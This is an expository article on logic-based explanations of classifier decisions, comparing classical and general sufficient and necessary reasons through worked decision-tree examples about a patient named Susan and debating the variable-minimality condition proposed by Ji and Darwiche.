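# General sufficient reasons: explaining a classifier's decision by ranges of feature values

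## Background: classifiers as formulas, and the classical sufficient reason

A general sufficient reason explains a single decision of a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into classes. It gives a set of allowed values for each of a few features, and every input that meets these conditions receives the same decision as the original input. Ji and Darwiche (2023) defined it in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* for features with more than two possible values, such as blood type. It extends the older notion of a sufficient reason, which fixes each chosen feature at its exact value in the original input.

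Both notions belong to a branch of explainable AI in which researchers write classifiers as logical formulas and accept only provable explanations. Most of the better-known explanation tools instead query the classifier on a sample of inputs and generalise from the results. Such explanations can be wrong. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites one that fitted both a refused bank loan and an approved one. However, Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, acknowledges that sampling methods tend to scale better, since logical methods require enough knowledge of the classifier to work out which inputs fall into which class.

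### Which input gets which decision

An instance gives a value to each of a classifier's features, and the classifier assigns each instance to one class. A decision tree does this through a chain of tests and a neural network through layers of arithmetic, but both compute a function from instances to classes. The logical approach explains only this function.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the example of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, that estimates the probability of pregnancy from three medical tests and outputs "yes" when the estimate passes 90 percent. Each test is positive or negative, so there are eight instances, and a small diagram of yes/no branches reproduces all eight decisions without using probabilities. The model sets the probability of pregnancy before any test at 0.87. According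 to Darwiche, that number could be anywhere between 0.684 and 0.970 without changing any decision. For the purpose of explanation, all the models in that range are the same classifier, so explanations of this sort don't show how much weight the model puts on a blood test.

To reason about the function, one writes it as a set of formulas, one per class. A class formula is true of exactly the instances in its class, so every instance satisfies exactly one formula. The term "class formula" comes from Darwiche and Ji's *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022); other researchers more often speak of a classifier's decision function or input-output behaviour. In a decision tree, each path that ends in the class gives a conjunction of tests, and joining these conjunctions with "or" gives the class formula. Other classifiers take more work to convert. Shih and colleagues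 proved that turning even a naive Bayes classifier into the kind of decision diagram they use is NP-hard, so no method will be fast in every case unless P equals NP.

Ji and Darwiche illustrate their definitions on a small decision tree for susceptibility to a disease. It has three features: age, which the tree tests only against 55 and which therefore needs just two values; weight (under, normal or over); and blood type (A, B, AB or O). That makes 24 instances. Every patient below 55 gets the decision "no". For patients of 55 and over, the decisions are these:

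| Weight | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normal | yes | yes | no | no |
| Over | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With · for "and" and + for "or", the class formula for "yes" is

(age ≥ 55) · [(weight = over) + (weight = normal) · (type ∈ {A, B}) + (weight = under) · (type ∈ {A, B, AB})]

It is true of nine instances. The formula for "no" is its negation and is true of the other fifteen. Darwiche uses the same tree in the 2023 tutorial, with diabetes in place of age.

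### Literals, terms and how to weaken them

A literal is a condition on one feature that allows some of its values but not all. For blood type, "type A or B" is a literal, but "type A, B, AB or O" is not, because it allows every value. A literal is simple if it allows exactly one value, as "type A" does.

A term joins literals on different features with "and". In the table above, a term that includes "55 or over" selects some rows and columns and covers the cells where they cross, which always form a box. The table's "yes" cells don't form a box, so no single term covers exactly those cells. An instance is the narrowest kind of term, with one simple literal for every feature.

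One condition is weaker than another if it holds wherever the other holds. A weaker condition covers at least as many instances, which is an advantage in an explanation because it leaves out more of what did not matter. An implicant of a formula is a term that guarantees the formula. A prime implicant is an implicant that cannot be weakened without losing this guarantee.

Logicians worked out most of this for features with two values. A literal on such a feature allows one value, and allowing the other as well removes the condition, so the only way to weaken a term is to drop literals from it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have a high grade average, work experience, or an earlier application. "Passed the exam, applied before, high grades" guarantees admission,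 but it is not prime, because it still guarantees admission without the high grades. "Passed the exam, applied before" is prime, because if either condition is dropped, some applicants who meet the other are rejected.

With three values there is a step in between. Darwiche shows it on an abstract formula in which X and Y have two values and Z has three, z₁, z₂ and z₃:

(x · z₁ + z₂) · (x · z₃ + y)

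The term x · y · z₁ guarantees this formula, since x and z₁ make the first bracket true and y makes the second true. None of the three conditions can be dropped. Without x, the first bracket can be false when Z is z₁. Without y, the second bracket can be false. Without the condition on Z, that feature may take the value z₃, and then the first bracket is false. By the two-valued standard, the term therefore cannot be reduced further. However, it can still be weakened, because if Z is z₂ instead of z₁, z₂ makes the first bracket true and y still makes the second true. Adding z₂ to the literal on Z gives "x, and y, and Z is z₁ or z₂", a weaker term that mentions the same three features and still guarantees the formula. This wider term is prime.

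Capturing that step required a new definition of "prime". In their 2022 paper, Darwiche and Ji already worked with many-valued features, but they called an implicant prime when no smaller set of its literals was an implicant. The term x · y · z₁ meets that definition but not the one Ji and Darwiche gave a year later, which requires that no term weaker than the implicant still imply the formula.

### The classical sufficient reason

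An explanation of a classifier's decision on an instance should depend on that instance. The class formula does not, and Darwiche remarks that it is a trivial explanation because it is the same for every instance in the class. It is still correct in a sense, since it is true of the instance, guarantees the decision, and is the weakest condition that guarantees it.

The classical sufficient reason gets that tie by using only the instance's own values. It is a minimal set of those values that guarantees the decision. The class stays the same however the other values change, but it may change if any value in the set is also allowed to vary. Shih and colleagues defined it in 2018 as the "PI-explanation", where PI stands for prime implicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same idea through abduction, the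 search for hypotheses that would account for an observation, and introduced the name "abductive explanation". Marques-Silva traces the recent work on formal explanation to these two teams, who worked independently. Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" in 2020.

Ji and Darwiche restate a classical sufficient reason as a weakest simple term τ such that I ⊨ τ ⊨ Δ, where I is the instance, Δ is the formula of its class, and ⊨ means "guarantees". The condition I ⊨ τ requires τ to be true of the instance. In the college example, the applicant Greg passed the exam, had applied before and had work experience, but did not have high grades. "Passed the exam, high grades" is a prime implicant of the admission formula, but it is not a sufficient reason for Greg's admission because it is not true of him. He has two sufficient reasons. One is that he passed the exam and had applied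 before, and the other is that he passed the exam and had work experience.

The guarantee covers every possible instance. Darwiche reproduces an example in which a neural network classifies black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels as the digit 0 or 1. For one image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 form a sufficient reason. The network therefore classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, including images that no person would take for a digit. Shih and colleagues describe the "anchor", a popular explanation based on sampling, as a probabilistic relative of the sufficient reason. An anchor makes the same decision highly likely under some distribution of inputs, whereas a sufficient reason makes it certain under every distribution.

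Although sufficient reasons are minimal, a decision can have many of them, and even the shortest can be a lot for a person to take in. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to infer the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision on one Republican has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contain nine votes each.

*ReasonX* (2026), a paper on declarative reasoning about explanations, points out that the definition also needs a complete instance. For example, a patient may be 55 or over with type O blood but have no recorded weight. The tree above classifies this patient as "yes" if overweight and "no" otherwise, so there is no decision to explain until the weight is known.

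To find one sufficient reason, Ignatiev and colleagues start from all the values of the instance and go through them one at a time. For each value, they use an automated solver to check whether the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. If so, they remove the value permanently. One pass is enough, with one solver call per feature, because a value that is needed early on is still needed later, when fewer others remain. Going through the values in a different order can produce a different reason. Finding a reason with the fewest possible values is much harder and can take exponentially many solver calls.

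### Susan's two reasons

Ji and Darwiche apply this to a patient named Susan, who is 55 or older, has blood type A and is overweight. The tree's decision for her is "yes".

Start from Susan's three values and try to drop the age. Type A and overweight do not guarantee "yes", because every patient below 55 gets "no". The age stays. Next try the blood type. What remains is "55 or over, and overweight", which is the bottom row of the table, and all four cells in it are "yes". So the blood type goes. Dropping the weight as well would leave only the age, and an older patient of normal weight with type O gets "no". The weight stays, and the pass ends with

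- age ≥ 55 and weight = over.

Now go through the values in another order, with the weight before the blood type. "55 or over, and type A" is the first column of the table, and its three cells are all "yes", so this time the weight goes. The blood type then has to stay, for the same reason as before: age alone is not enough. The result is

- age ≥ 55 and type = A.

There are no other sufficient reasons, because any sufficient reason must contain the age, the age alone does not suffice, and all three values together are not minimal. In the table, Susan's cell lies in a row and a column that contain only "yes", and these correspond to the two classical reasons.

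Each of them makes one feature irrelevant. Given Susan's age and weight, her blood type could have been anything without changing the decision, and the same is true of her weight given her age and blood type. A classical reason is much less informative about the remaining features, because it can only repeat Susan's values. That restriction was harmless when features had two values. Shih and colleagues noted in 2018 that their definition extends directly to features with more values, and most later work kept the restriction to single values. Marques-Silva mentions that literals could use sets of values instead, but keeps to single values for simplicity.

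A doctor who reads the reason "55 or over, and type A" learns that Susan's weight made no difference, but not whether her type had to be A. The classifier may single out type A, or one or two of the other three types might also have led to the same decision at any weight. The classical reason would be the same in both cases.

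## One patient, two classifiers that give the same decision

To answer the doctor's question, an explanation has to state which other blood types would have led to the same decision. Ji and Darwiche make room for this by lifting the restriction to single values. They define a general sufficient reason for the decision on an instance I, whose class has the formula Δ, as a term τ that meets two conditions:

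1. τ is a weakest term such that I ⊨ τ ⊨ Δ.
2. No term that meets condition 1 uses only a strict subset of τ's features.

Condition 1 is the definition of the classical reason without the word "simple", so the literals may now include values that the instance does not have. Since τ is a weakest such term, adding a value to one of its literals or removing a literal would admit an instance from another class.

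Condition 2 compares terms by the features they mention, regardless of how many values they allow. A term that meets this condition is variable-minimal. The condition rules out terms that include a feature the decision on this instance doesn't need.

### Susan's general reasons

Susan's general reasons must include her age, as her classical ones did, and the only literal on age that is true of her is "55 or over". The remaining step is to find the boxes in the table of older patients that contain her cell (overweight, type A), contain only "yes", and cannot be enlarged without including a "no".

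Start with the bottom row, which holds the overweight patients. To widen it, one would have to add another weight. The row for normal weight contains "no" for types AB and O, and the row for underweight contains "no" for type O, so neither can join. The box stays at four cells, and the reason is the same as the classical one:

- age ≥ 55 and weight = over.

Now start with the column for type A. The column for type B is also "yes" at every weight, so B can join. Type AB cannot, because an older patient of normal weight with type AB gets "no". Type O fails at two weights. The result is

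- age ≥ 55 and type ∈ {A, B}.

One more box meets condition 1, but it restricts all three features. Each of the two terms above restricts only two, so condition 2 rules out the third box.

The doctor now knows that type B, like type A, would have guaranteed the decision at any weight, and that AB and O would not. Ji and Darwiche say that what matters is that the type is A or B, or equivalently that it is neither AB nor O. Susan would still have received the same decision with AB or O, because she is overweight and every overweight patient of 55 or over gets "yes". The literal leaves out these two types because each would break the guarantee for some older patient, so "neither AB nor O" does not mean that either type would change the decision for every patient. Even some patients who are not overweight get "yes" with one of these types, such as an underweight patient of 55 or over with type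 AB.

The reason based on weight is the same in both versions, but it is more informative in the general one. The classical version doesn't show whether normal weight would also have been enough. The general version would have included normal weight if it were enough, so leaving it out means that it was not.

A decision can have a larger number of general reasons than classical reasons. Ji and Darwiche give an abstract example with two features, X and Y. Each has three values, and a class contains only the instances (x₁, y₁), (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). The only classical reason for the decision on (x₁, y₁) consists of both its values. Either value can be widened, but not both together, because (x₂, y₂) lies outside the class. This gives two general reasons, "x₁, and y₁ or y₂" and "x₁ or x₂, and y₁". Both use the same two features, whereas two different classical reasons for one decision can never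 use the same set of features.

### The second tree

Ji and Darwiche then compare this classifier with a variant of it. Call the original tree 1 and the variant tree 2. Tree 2 also tests age first. Among patients of 55 or over, it gives "yes" to everyone who is overweight or of normal weight. It tests the blood type of underweight patients, and gives "yes" for A and O and "no" for B and AB. Below 55 it ignores weight and gives "yes" only for type B. Its class formula for "yes" is

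(age ≥ 55) · [(weight ∈ {normal, over}) + (weight = under) · (type ∈ {A, O})] + (age < 55) · (type = B)

The table below shows both trees' decisions for patients aged 55 or over, based on Ji and Darwiche's drawings of the trees. Each cell gives tree 1's decision, then tree 2's.

| Weight | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / no | no / yes |
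| Normal | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Over | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |

Tree 1 gives "yes" in nine of the twelve cells and tree 2 in ten, but the trees disagree in five cells: underweight with type B, AB or O, and normal weight with type AB or O. They also disagree on patients below 55 with type B, whatever their weight. That makes eight disagreements among the 24 instances.

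Both trees give "yes" for Susan, and her classical reasons are the same under both. As in tree 1, her row and her column in tree 2 contain only "yes", her age alone does not guarantee "yes", and an overweight patient below 55 with type A gets "no".

Her general reasons differ. Under tree 2 the bottom row can grow, because the row for normal weight is now "yes" throughout. The row for underweight cannot join it, since it contains "no" for B and AB. The column for type A can take in type O, but not B or AB, which fail for underweight patients. Susan's general sufficient reasons under tree 2 are therefore

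- age ≥ 55 and weight ∈ {normal, over}
- age ≥ 55 and type ∈ {A, O}.

Condition 2 removes nothing here. A box that includes underweight patients can include only blood types A and O, but it can extend to every weight. A box without underweight patients can extend to every blood type. So these two are the only boxes around Susan that cannot grow.

The number of instances that each reason covers shows how much the wider literals add:

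| Susan's reasons | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, age and blood type | 3 | 3 |
| Classical, age and weight | 4 | 4 |
| Both classical reasons together | 6 | 6 |
| General, age and blood type | 6 | 6 |
| General, age and weight | 4 | 8 |
| Both general reasons together | 8 | 10 |
| All "yes" instances of 55 or over | 9 | 10 |

The combined total for two reasons is smaller than the sum of their separate totals because their boxes overlap. The two reasons based on blood type have equal coverage but cover different people, because tree 1 accepts type B at every weight and tree 2 accepts type O.

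### Why the classical reasons cannot tell the trees apart

Susan's three values form eight subsets, including the empty one. Her classical reasons depend only on which of these subsets guarantee "yes". The same three do so in both trees: her age with her weight, her age with her blood type, and all three values together.

Each of these checks fixes some of Susan's values and lets the other features take every possible value. None of them tests type B alone or normal weight alone. Six cells of the table lie outside Susan's row and column, and all five disagreements among older patients are in those six. For her classical reasons, the only thing that matters about these cells is whether all six are "yes", in which case her age alone would be enough.

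Suppose that everyone below 55 gets "no", as in tree 1, and that Susan's row and column contain only "yes". There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill the other six cells, each giving a different classifier. Susan has the same two classical reasons under all of these classifiers except the one with "yes" in all six cells, so her reasons aren't enough to tell the other 63 apart.

General sufficient reasons sort the 63 classifiers into 21 groups, according to which other rows and columns are "yes" throughout. Either one or neither of the two other rows can be "yes" throughout, which gives three possibilities. None, one or two of the three other columns can be "yes" throughout, which gives seven. All 21 combinations occur.

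Susan's general sufficient reasons determine the rest of the table under tree 2, but only partly under tree 1. Under tree 2, her two general reasons cover ten of the twelve cells, and the remaining two must be "no". If an underweight patient with type B got "yes", the whole column for B would be "yes" and B would appear in the literal. Under tree 1, the general reasons cover eight cells and leave four open. The columns for AB and O must each contain a "no", as must the rows for underweight and normal weight. But the decision for an underweight patient with type AB is "yes", and changing it to "no" would not affect Susan's general sufficient reasons.

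Susan's classical reasons are correct for both trees, and one might object that an explanation of her decision need not cover patients who differ from her. Ji and Darwiche claim an advantage for the general reasons mainly when someone wants to learn about the classifier's behaviour beyond the one decision. A doctor might want this for another older patient, of normal weight and type O. Susan's classical reasons don't determine that patient's decision under either tree, but under tree 2 either of Susan's general reasons is enough to establish that the patient also gets "yes".

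The gain is limited because a general sufficient reason is still true of Susan, so it covers only a region around her. Tree 2 gives "yes" to three kinds of patient below 55, all with type B, and none of her reasons covers them. Changing those three decisions to "no" would not change any of her reasons, classical or general.

### With two-valued features the difference disappears

Susan's age appears in the same form in every reason so far because age has only two values in these trees. A literal on age allows exactly one of them, so any such literal that is true of Susan allows only her own value.

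When every feature has two values, every literal names a single value. Any term that is true of the instance then consists of some of the instance's own values, so it is simple, and condition 1 becomes the definition of the classical reason. Condition 2 adds nothing. If two terms met condition 1 and one used a strict subset of the other's features, the shorter term would be the longer one with some literals removed, because both repeat the instance's values. The shorter term would therefore be weaker, so the longer one could not be a weakest term, as condition 1 requires. The two definitions thus pick out the same terms. For example, the two classical reasons for admitting Greg, the college applicant, are also the general reasons.

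### Necessary reasons: what would change the decision

A sufficient reason gives conditions that guarantee the decision stays the same. Darwiche and Ji introduced the name "necessary reason" for the explanation of what it would take to change the decision. For classifiers with two classes, a necessary reason matches the "contrastive explanation", which Ignatiev and three co-authors had formalised in 2020.

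A necessary reason is a clause, a set of literals on different features joined by "or". The instance satisfies all of these literals, so violating the clause means changing every feature in it. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) gives an example with three true-or-false features, D, E and F. An instance belongs to the class if E is false, or if D and F are both true. In one instance, D and F are true and E is false. One of its necessary reasons is "D is true or E is false". Violating it requires both making D false and making E true, and the instance then leaves the class. The other necessary reason, "E is false or F is true", works the same way.

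With two-valued features there is only one way to violate such a clause, since each feature has only one other value to take. Susan's case is less simple. Under both trees she has the same two classical necessary reasons:

- age ≥ 55
- weight = over, or type = A.

The one about age is easy to check, because making Susan younger than 55 and changing nothing else gives "no" in both trees. Violating the other requires changing both her weight and her blood type. There are two other weights and three other blood types, which makes six possible changes. The definition guarantees only that at least one of the six flips the decision. Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that a classical necessary reason identifies the features to change but not how to change them.

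Under tree 1, three of the six changes turn Susan's "yes" into "no": normal weight with type AB, normal weight with type O, and underweight with type O. Under tree 2, two do: underweight with type B and underweight with type AB. The sixth change, to normal weight with type B, flips neither tree's decision. No change flips the decision under both trees, yet their classical necessary reasons are identical.

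### General necessary reasons

Ji and Darwiche strengthen the guarantee from "some" to "every". Let σ be a clause whose literals are all true of the instance, let ¬σ be its negation, and let I∖σ stand for the instance's values on the features that σ does not mention. The formula (I∖σ) · ¬σ then describes all the instances that result from violating σ while leaving the other features alone. The two definitions differ in what they require of these instances:

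- For a classical necessary reason, (I∖σ) · ¬σ ⊭ Δ. At least one of the instances falls outside the class.
- For a general necessary reason, (I∖σ) · ¬σ ⊨ ¬Δ. All of them fall outside the class.

A classical necessary reason is a strongest simple clause that meets its requirement. A general necessary reason is a strongest clause of any kind that meets the second requirement. It must also be variable-minimal, because otherwise it could require changing more features than necessary to flip the decision.

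Each of Susan's general necessary reasons in the table is a clause that negates a box of "no" cells outside her row and column. A strongest clause is true of as few instances as possible, so its box cannot be made larger. Under tree 1, the three "no" cells form an L, which contains two such boxes. One is type O with underweight or normal weight, and the other is normal weight with type AB or O. Negating the first box gives the clause "the type is A, B or AB, or the weight is over", and negating the second gives another clause. Under tree 2, the two "no" cells form a single box, so there is only one clause. The reason about age is the same for both trees.

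| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical necessary reasons | age ≥ 55 | age ≥ 55 |
| | weight = over, or type = A | weight = over, or type = A |
| General necessary reasons | age ≥ 55 | age ≥ 55 |
| | weight = over, or type ∈ {A, B, AB} | weight ∈ {normal, over}, or type ∈ {A, O} |
| | weight ∈ {under, over}, or type ∈ {A, B} | |

Each of tree 1's two clauses on weight and blood type can be violated by two changes. The change to normal weight with type O violates both clauses, so there are three changes in total, and these are exactly the ones that flip tree 1's decision. Tree 2's single clause can be violated by exactly the two changes that flip tree 2's decision.

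Susan's general necessary reasons therefore identify every "no" among the older patients in both trees. They also settle the case that her general sufficient reasons left open under tree 1, an underweight patient with type AB. If that patient got "no", all four cells for underweight or normal weight with type AB or O would be "no" and form one larger box, so a single stronger clause would replace the two in the table. The same reasoning applies to all 63 classifiers in the count above, because every "no" cell lies in some box of "no" that cannot grow. General necessary reasons therefore give 63 different explanations across these classifiers, whereas general sufficient reasons give 21 and classical reasons of either kind give one.

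The word "every" in the guarantee applies only to changes that leave the remaining features alone. The 2026 paper by Ji and Darwiche describes the guarantee more loosely, as if any change to the instance that violates a general necessary reason were sure to alter the decision. Tree 2 is a counterexample to this looser version. If Susan were below 55 and otherwise the same, she would violate "age ≥ 55" and get "no". If she also had type B, she would still violate "age ≥ 55" but get "yes".

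## A wider condition that the definition rejects

Under tree 1, condition 2 rules out one of the three boxes around Susan's cell, because its term restricts all three features. Ji and Darwiche give an abstract example in which the rejected term covers more instances than the one that remains. It has three features, X, Y and Z, with three values each. Write x₁₂ for "X is x₁ or x₂", and likewise for Y and Z. The class formula is

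x₁ · y₁ + x₁₂ · y₁₂ · z₁

and the instance is x₁ · y₁ · z₁. The table shows which values of X and Y put an instance in the class, and whether this depends on Z.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | always | only with z₁ | never |
| x₂ | only with z₁ | only with z₁ | never |
| x₃ | never | never | never |

The class contains six of the 27 instances. Both terms in its formula are prime implicants that are true of the instance. The two-feature term, x₁ · y₁, covers three instances, one for each value of Z. Adding x₂ to it would admit x₂ · y₁ · z₂, which is outside the class, and adding y₂ would admit x₁ · y₂ · z₂, which is also outside. The three-feature term, x₁₂ · y₁₂ · z₁, covers four instances. Adding x₃ or y₃ to it would admit a "never" cell, and adding another value of Z would admit an instance with x₂ and y₂ that is outside the class.

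No other term meets condition 1. The set {X, Y} is a strict subset of {X, Y, Z}, so condition 2 leaves only x₁ · y₁. The instance therefore has only one general sufficient reason, which covers half of the class.

The difference in coverage can be much larger. Suppose each feature has ten values and the three-feature term allows the first nine values of X and the first nine of Y. The definition then keeps a term that covers 10 instances and rejects one that covers 81.

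### The argument for rejecting it

Ji and Darwiche's argument is about which of the instance's own values a term picks out. Narrowing a term that is true of the instance means replacing each of its literals with the instance's own value for that feature. Narrowing x₁ · y₁ changes nothing. Narrowing x₁₂ · y₁₂ · z₁ gives x₁ · y₁ · z₁, which is the whole instance. But x₁ and y₁ together already guarantee the class, so z₁ is redundant.

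Their Proposition 8 generalizes this. Let τ and τ′ be two terms that meet condition 1, where τ′ uses a strict subset of τ's features.

1. Both terms are true of the instance, so narrowing each one gives the instance's values on that term's features.
2. The features of τ′ are all features of τ, so the narrowed τ′ is a part of the narrowed τ.
3. The narrowed τ′ is at least as strong as τ′, so it guarantees the class too.

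The narrowed τ therefore contains at least one unnecessary value, so it isn't a classical sufficient reason. By the same proposition, narrowing τ does give a classical sufficient reason if no such τ′ exists.

This kind of redundancy appears only after narrowing. In the original three-feature term, the literal on Z is necessary because without it the term would admit x₂ · y₂ · z₂. So the argument is convincing if an explanation is meant to identify which of the instance's values were enough for the decision, but less convincing if the explanation is meant to show how far those values could have varied. The three-feature term shows that X could have been x₂ and Y could have been y₂, provided that Z stayed at z₁, while the two-feature term gives no information about x₂ or y₂.

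### How general reasons contain the classical ones

The variable-minimal condition also ensures that a set of the instance's values is a classical sufficient reason if and only if it results from narrowing some general sufficient reason (Proposition 9).

The proof needs two facts. First, narrowing a term preserves its guarantee, because the narrowed term is at least as strong. Second, any term that guarantees the class can be widened until it is a weakest such term, and widening may remove features but never adds any.

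For the first direction, let τ be the result of widening a classical sufficient reason s as far as possible. Every feature of τ is a feature of s, so narrowing τ gives some or all of the values in s, and these values guarantee the class. Since s is minimal, narrowing τ must give back all of s. τ is also variable-minimal. If another term met condition 1 with a strict subset of τ's features, narrowing that term would give a strict subset of s that guarantees the class, and s would not be minimal. So τ is a general sufficient reason.

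For the other direction, start with a general sufficient reason τ and narrow it to s. The values in s guarantee the class. Suppose a strict subset of them were enough. Widening this subset as far as possible would give a term that meets condition 1 and whose features are a strict subset of τ's. Condition 2 forbids this, so s is minimal and hence a classical sufficient reason.

Every general sufficient reason is therefore a classical one that has been widened as far as the class allows. Under tree 2, for example, Susan's reason "55 or over, and type A or O" narrows to "55 or over, and type A". The first direction of the proof shows that each classical reason can be widened into a term that meets condition 1, even without condition 2. Only the other direction depends on condition 2. Darwiche illustrates this with the third box from tree 1, whose term narrows to all three of the patient's values.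 Those three values are not a classical reason, because two of them are enough.

### A definition that accepts every prime implicant

Condition 2 was a later addition. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), which Darwiche also co-wrote, proposed explanations whose literals allow several values. It defines a PI-explanation for many-valued features as any prime implicant of the class formula that is consistent with the instance. This definition is equivalent to condition 1 alone, so it would accept both terms in the example above.

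They illustrate the idea with a small decision tree on two numbers, X and Y. The tree compares X with 2 and 6, and Y with −7. It gives a positive decision if X is at least 2 and below 6, or if X is below 2 and Y is at least −7. For the instance X = 3 and Y = 12, there are two prime implicants:

- X is at least 2 and below 6
- X is below 6, and Y is at least −7.

Only the first would count under the classical definition. Choi and colleagues point out that the decision would also have stayed the same for any X below 6, as long as Y was at least −7, and they treat this condition as an explanation too. Ji and Darwiche's definition rejects the condition because it uses both features when X alone is enough.

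The two definitions reflect different ideas of what an explanation is. Choi and colleagues describe theirs as an abstraction of the instance that triggers the same decision, and an abstraction may need more features to cover other instances. They also expect critics to call any definition of "explanation" too narrow. Ji and Darwiche want the explanation to also identify a minimal part of the instance, so they object that the 2020 definition lacks the properties in Propositions 8 and 9.

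Darwiche's tutorial does not keep strictly to the narrower idea. One of its patients, Rob, has diabetes, is underweight and has type A blood. Darwiche explains the decision for Rob through the general reason, the weakest condition that can be built with "and" and "or" from literals true of the instance. One justification Darwiche reads from it is that Rob has diabetes, is not of normal weight and does not have type O blood. This is the third box from tree 1, with diabetes in place of age. It is not one of Rob's general sufficient reasons, because "diabetes, and type A or B" uses fewer features.

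### What Susan's reasons leave out

For Susan under tree 1, the rejected term is

- age ≥ 55 and weight ∈ {under, over} and type ∈ {A, B, AB}.

It covers six of the nine "yes" cells in the table of older patients, including the one cell that her two accepted reasons do not cover, which is for underweight patients with type AB.

If that patient got "no" instead, Susan's general necessary reasons would change but her general sufficient reasons would not. So two different classifiers can have the same general sufficient reasons for an instance, just as trees 1 and 2 have the same classical ones for Susan.

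Condition 2 causes all of this loss. In each of the 63 ways of filling in the table that leave Susan's classical reasons unchanged, her row and column contain only "yes". If some other cell is also "yes", then that cell, Susan's cell and the two cells that complete the rectangle form a box of "yes" cells. This box lies inside one that cannot grow, so some term that meets condition 1 covers the cell. The full list of such terms therefore determines every cell in the table. Choi and colleagues' definition gives 63 different explanations for the 63 classifiers, whereas general sufficient reasons give only 21.

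However, the full list can be very long. Suppose that two features each take whole-number values from 0 to 10, and that the decision is "yes" unless the two values are equal and above zero. Take the instance in which both are 0. A box of "yes" cells around this instance cannot allow the same value above zero for both features. If the box cannot grow, it must allow each value from 1 to 10 for exactly one feature. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such boxes, and each gives a prime implicant. Only two of these prime implicants restrict a single feature, one by requiring the first value to be 0 and the other by requiring the second value to be 0. These two are the general sufficient reasons, and condition 2 rejects the other 1,022.

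The two remaining terms are easy to read, but together they cover only 21 of the 111 "yes" instances, while some of the rejected terms cover 36 each. A reader could hardly use a list of 1,024 explanations, so some selection is necessary. Condition 2 selects terms by their features, regardless of how many instances each term covers.

### The same loss among necessary reasons

General necessary reasons must also be variable-minimal. Ji and Darwiche derive these reasons as clauses that follow from the general reason, and here the condition also removes misleading clauses. In their example, there are three three-valued features and the instance is x₁ · y₁ · z₁. Nine instances lie outside the class, and each differs from the original in exactly two features. One of the strongest clauses that follow from the general reason is "x₁ or y₁ or z₁", but violating it means changing all three features,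 which never changes the decision. The variable-minimal condition removes this clause, and Ji and Darwiche prove that every clause it keeps has the required guarantee.

The condition also removes clauses that do have the guarantee. In the example at the start of this section, the general necessary reasons are "x₁ or x₂" and "y₁ or y₂". They show that changing X to x₃ or Y to y₃ flips the decision. Changing X to x₂ and Z to z₂ together also flips it, though neither change is enough alone. The clause "x₁ or z₁" would have identified this pair, and every way of violating it while Y stays the same flips the decision. The condition rejects this clause because "x₁ or x₂" uses only X.

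The clause does suggest some changes that are larger than necessary, which the condition exists to prevent. Two of the four ways to violate the clause change X to x₃, which would flip the decision without any change to Z. The other two change X to x₂ and do need the change to Z. By rejecting the whole clause, the condition also excludes these two changes, not just the two that are larger than necessary.

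The condition is still in use, and it has the same effect in a medical example by Zhang and Darwiche. A classifier uses blood pressure, heart rate and a CT scan to diagnose one of three types of a disease, numbered 0 to 2. It diagnoses type 2 for a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan. The general necessary reasons are "blood pressure is low or high" and "the scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high". The condition rejects a third clause, "blood pressure is high, or heart rate is normal or high".

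If this patient's blood pressure and heart rate were both low, the diagnosis would be type 0, but either change alone would leave it at type 2. The patient with both changes still satisfies both general necessary reasons, so neither reason identifies this change. Zhang and Darwiche recover the rejected clause when they ask the narrower question of why the diagnosis was not type 0.

### Coverage as a measure of redundancy

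Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, judge an explanation's redundancy by its coverage, the set of instances to which it applies. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same instances and more. They work with single values, but the test also applies to terms whose literals allow several.

By this test, neither term in Ji and Darwiche's example is redundant. Only the two-feature term covers x₁ · y₁ · z₂, and only the three-feature term covers x₂ · y₂ · z₁. Condition 1 is already a coverage test, because a term is weakest when no other term that guarantees the class covers all the same instances and more. Condition 2 compares terms by their features instead, and the two conditions can give different results because a term with more features does not always cover fewer instances. With two-valued features, condition 2 adds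 nothing to condition 1.

Another way to compare the terms is to count the instances they cover. The three-feature term covers more, four against three, but this count gives every instance the same weight. If z₁ is rare in practice, the two-feature term may apply to far more actual cases. The method for finding anchors, which are sampling-based explanations, takes frequency into account by looking for a condition with a high probability of applying to a random instance.

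Coverage can also help select a small set of explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes all the images that show a given model behaviour and measures the largest number of them that K explanations can cover together. Finding the best K explanations is NP-hard in general. For each of the four behaviours in the study, at least one of the methods compared covered every image with five explanations or fewer.

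By this measure, condition 2 does better for Susan under tree 1 than in the example with X, Y and Z. Her two general sufficient reasons cover eight of the nine "yes" cells, and no two of her three terms cover more. In the example with X, Y and Z, the definition rejects the best single term.

### When some combinations cannot occur

All the counts so far treat every combination of values as possible, but features in real data often constrain one another. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. The explanation "drug A was prescribed and drug B was not" can then be shortened to "drug A was prescribed", because the second half follows from the first.

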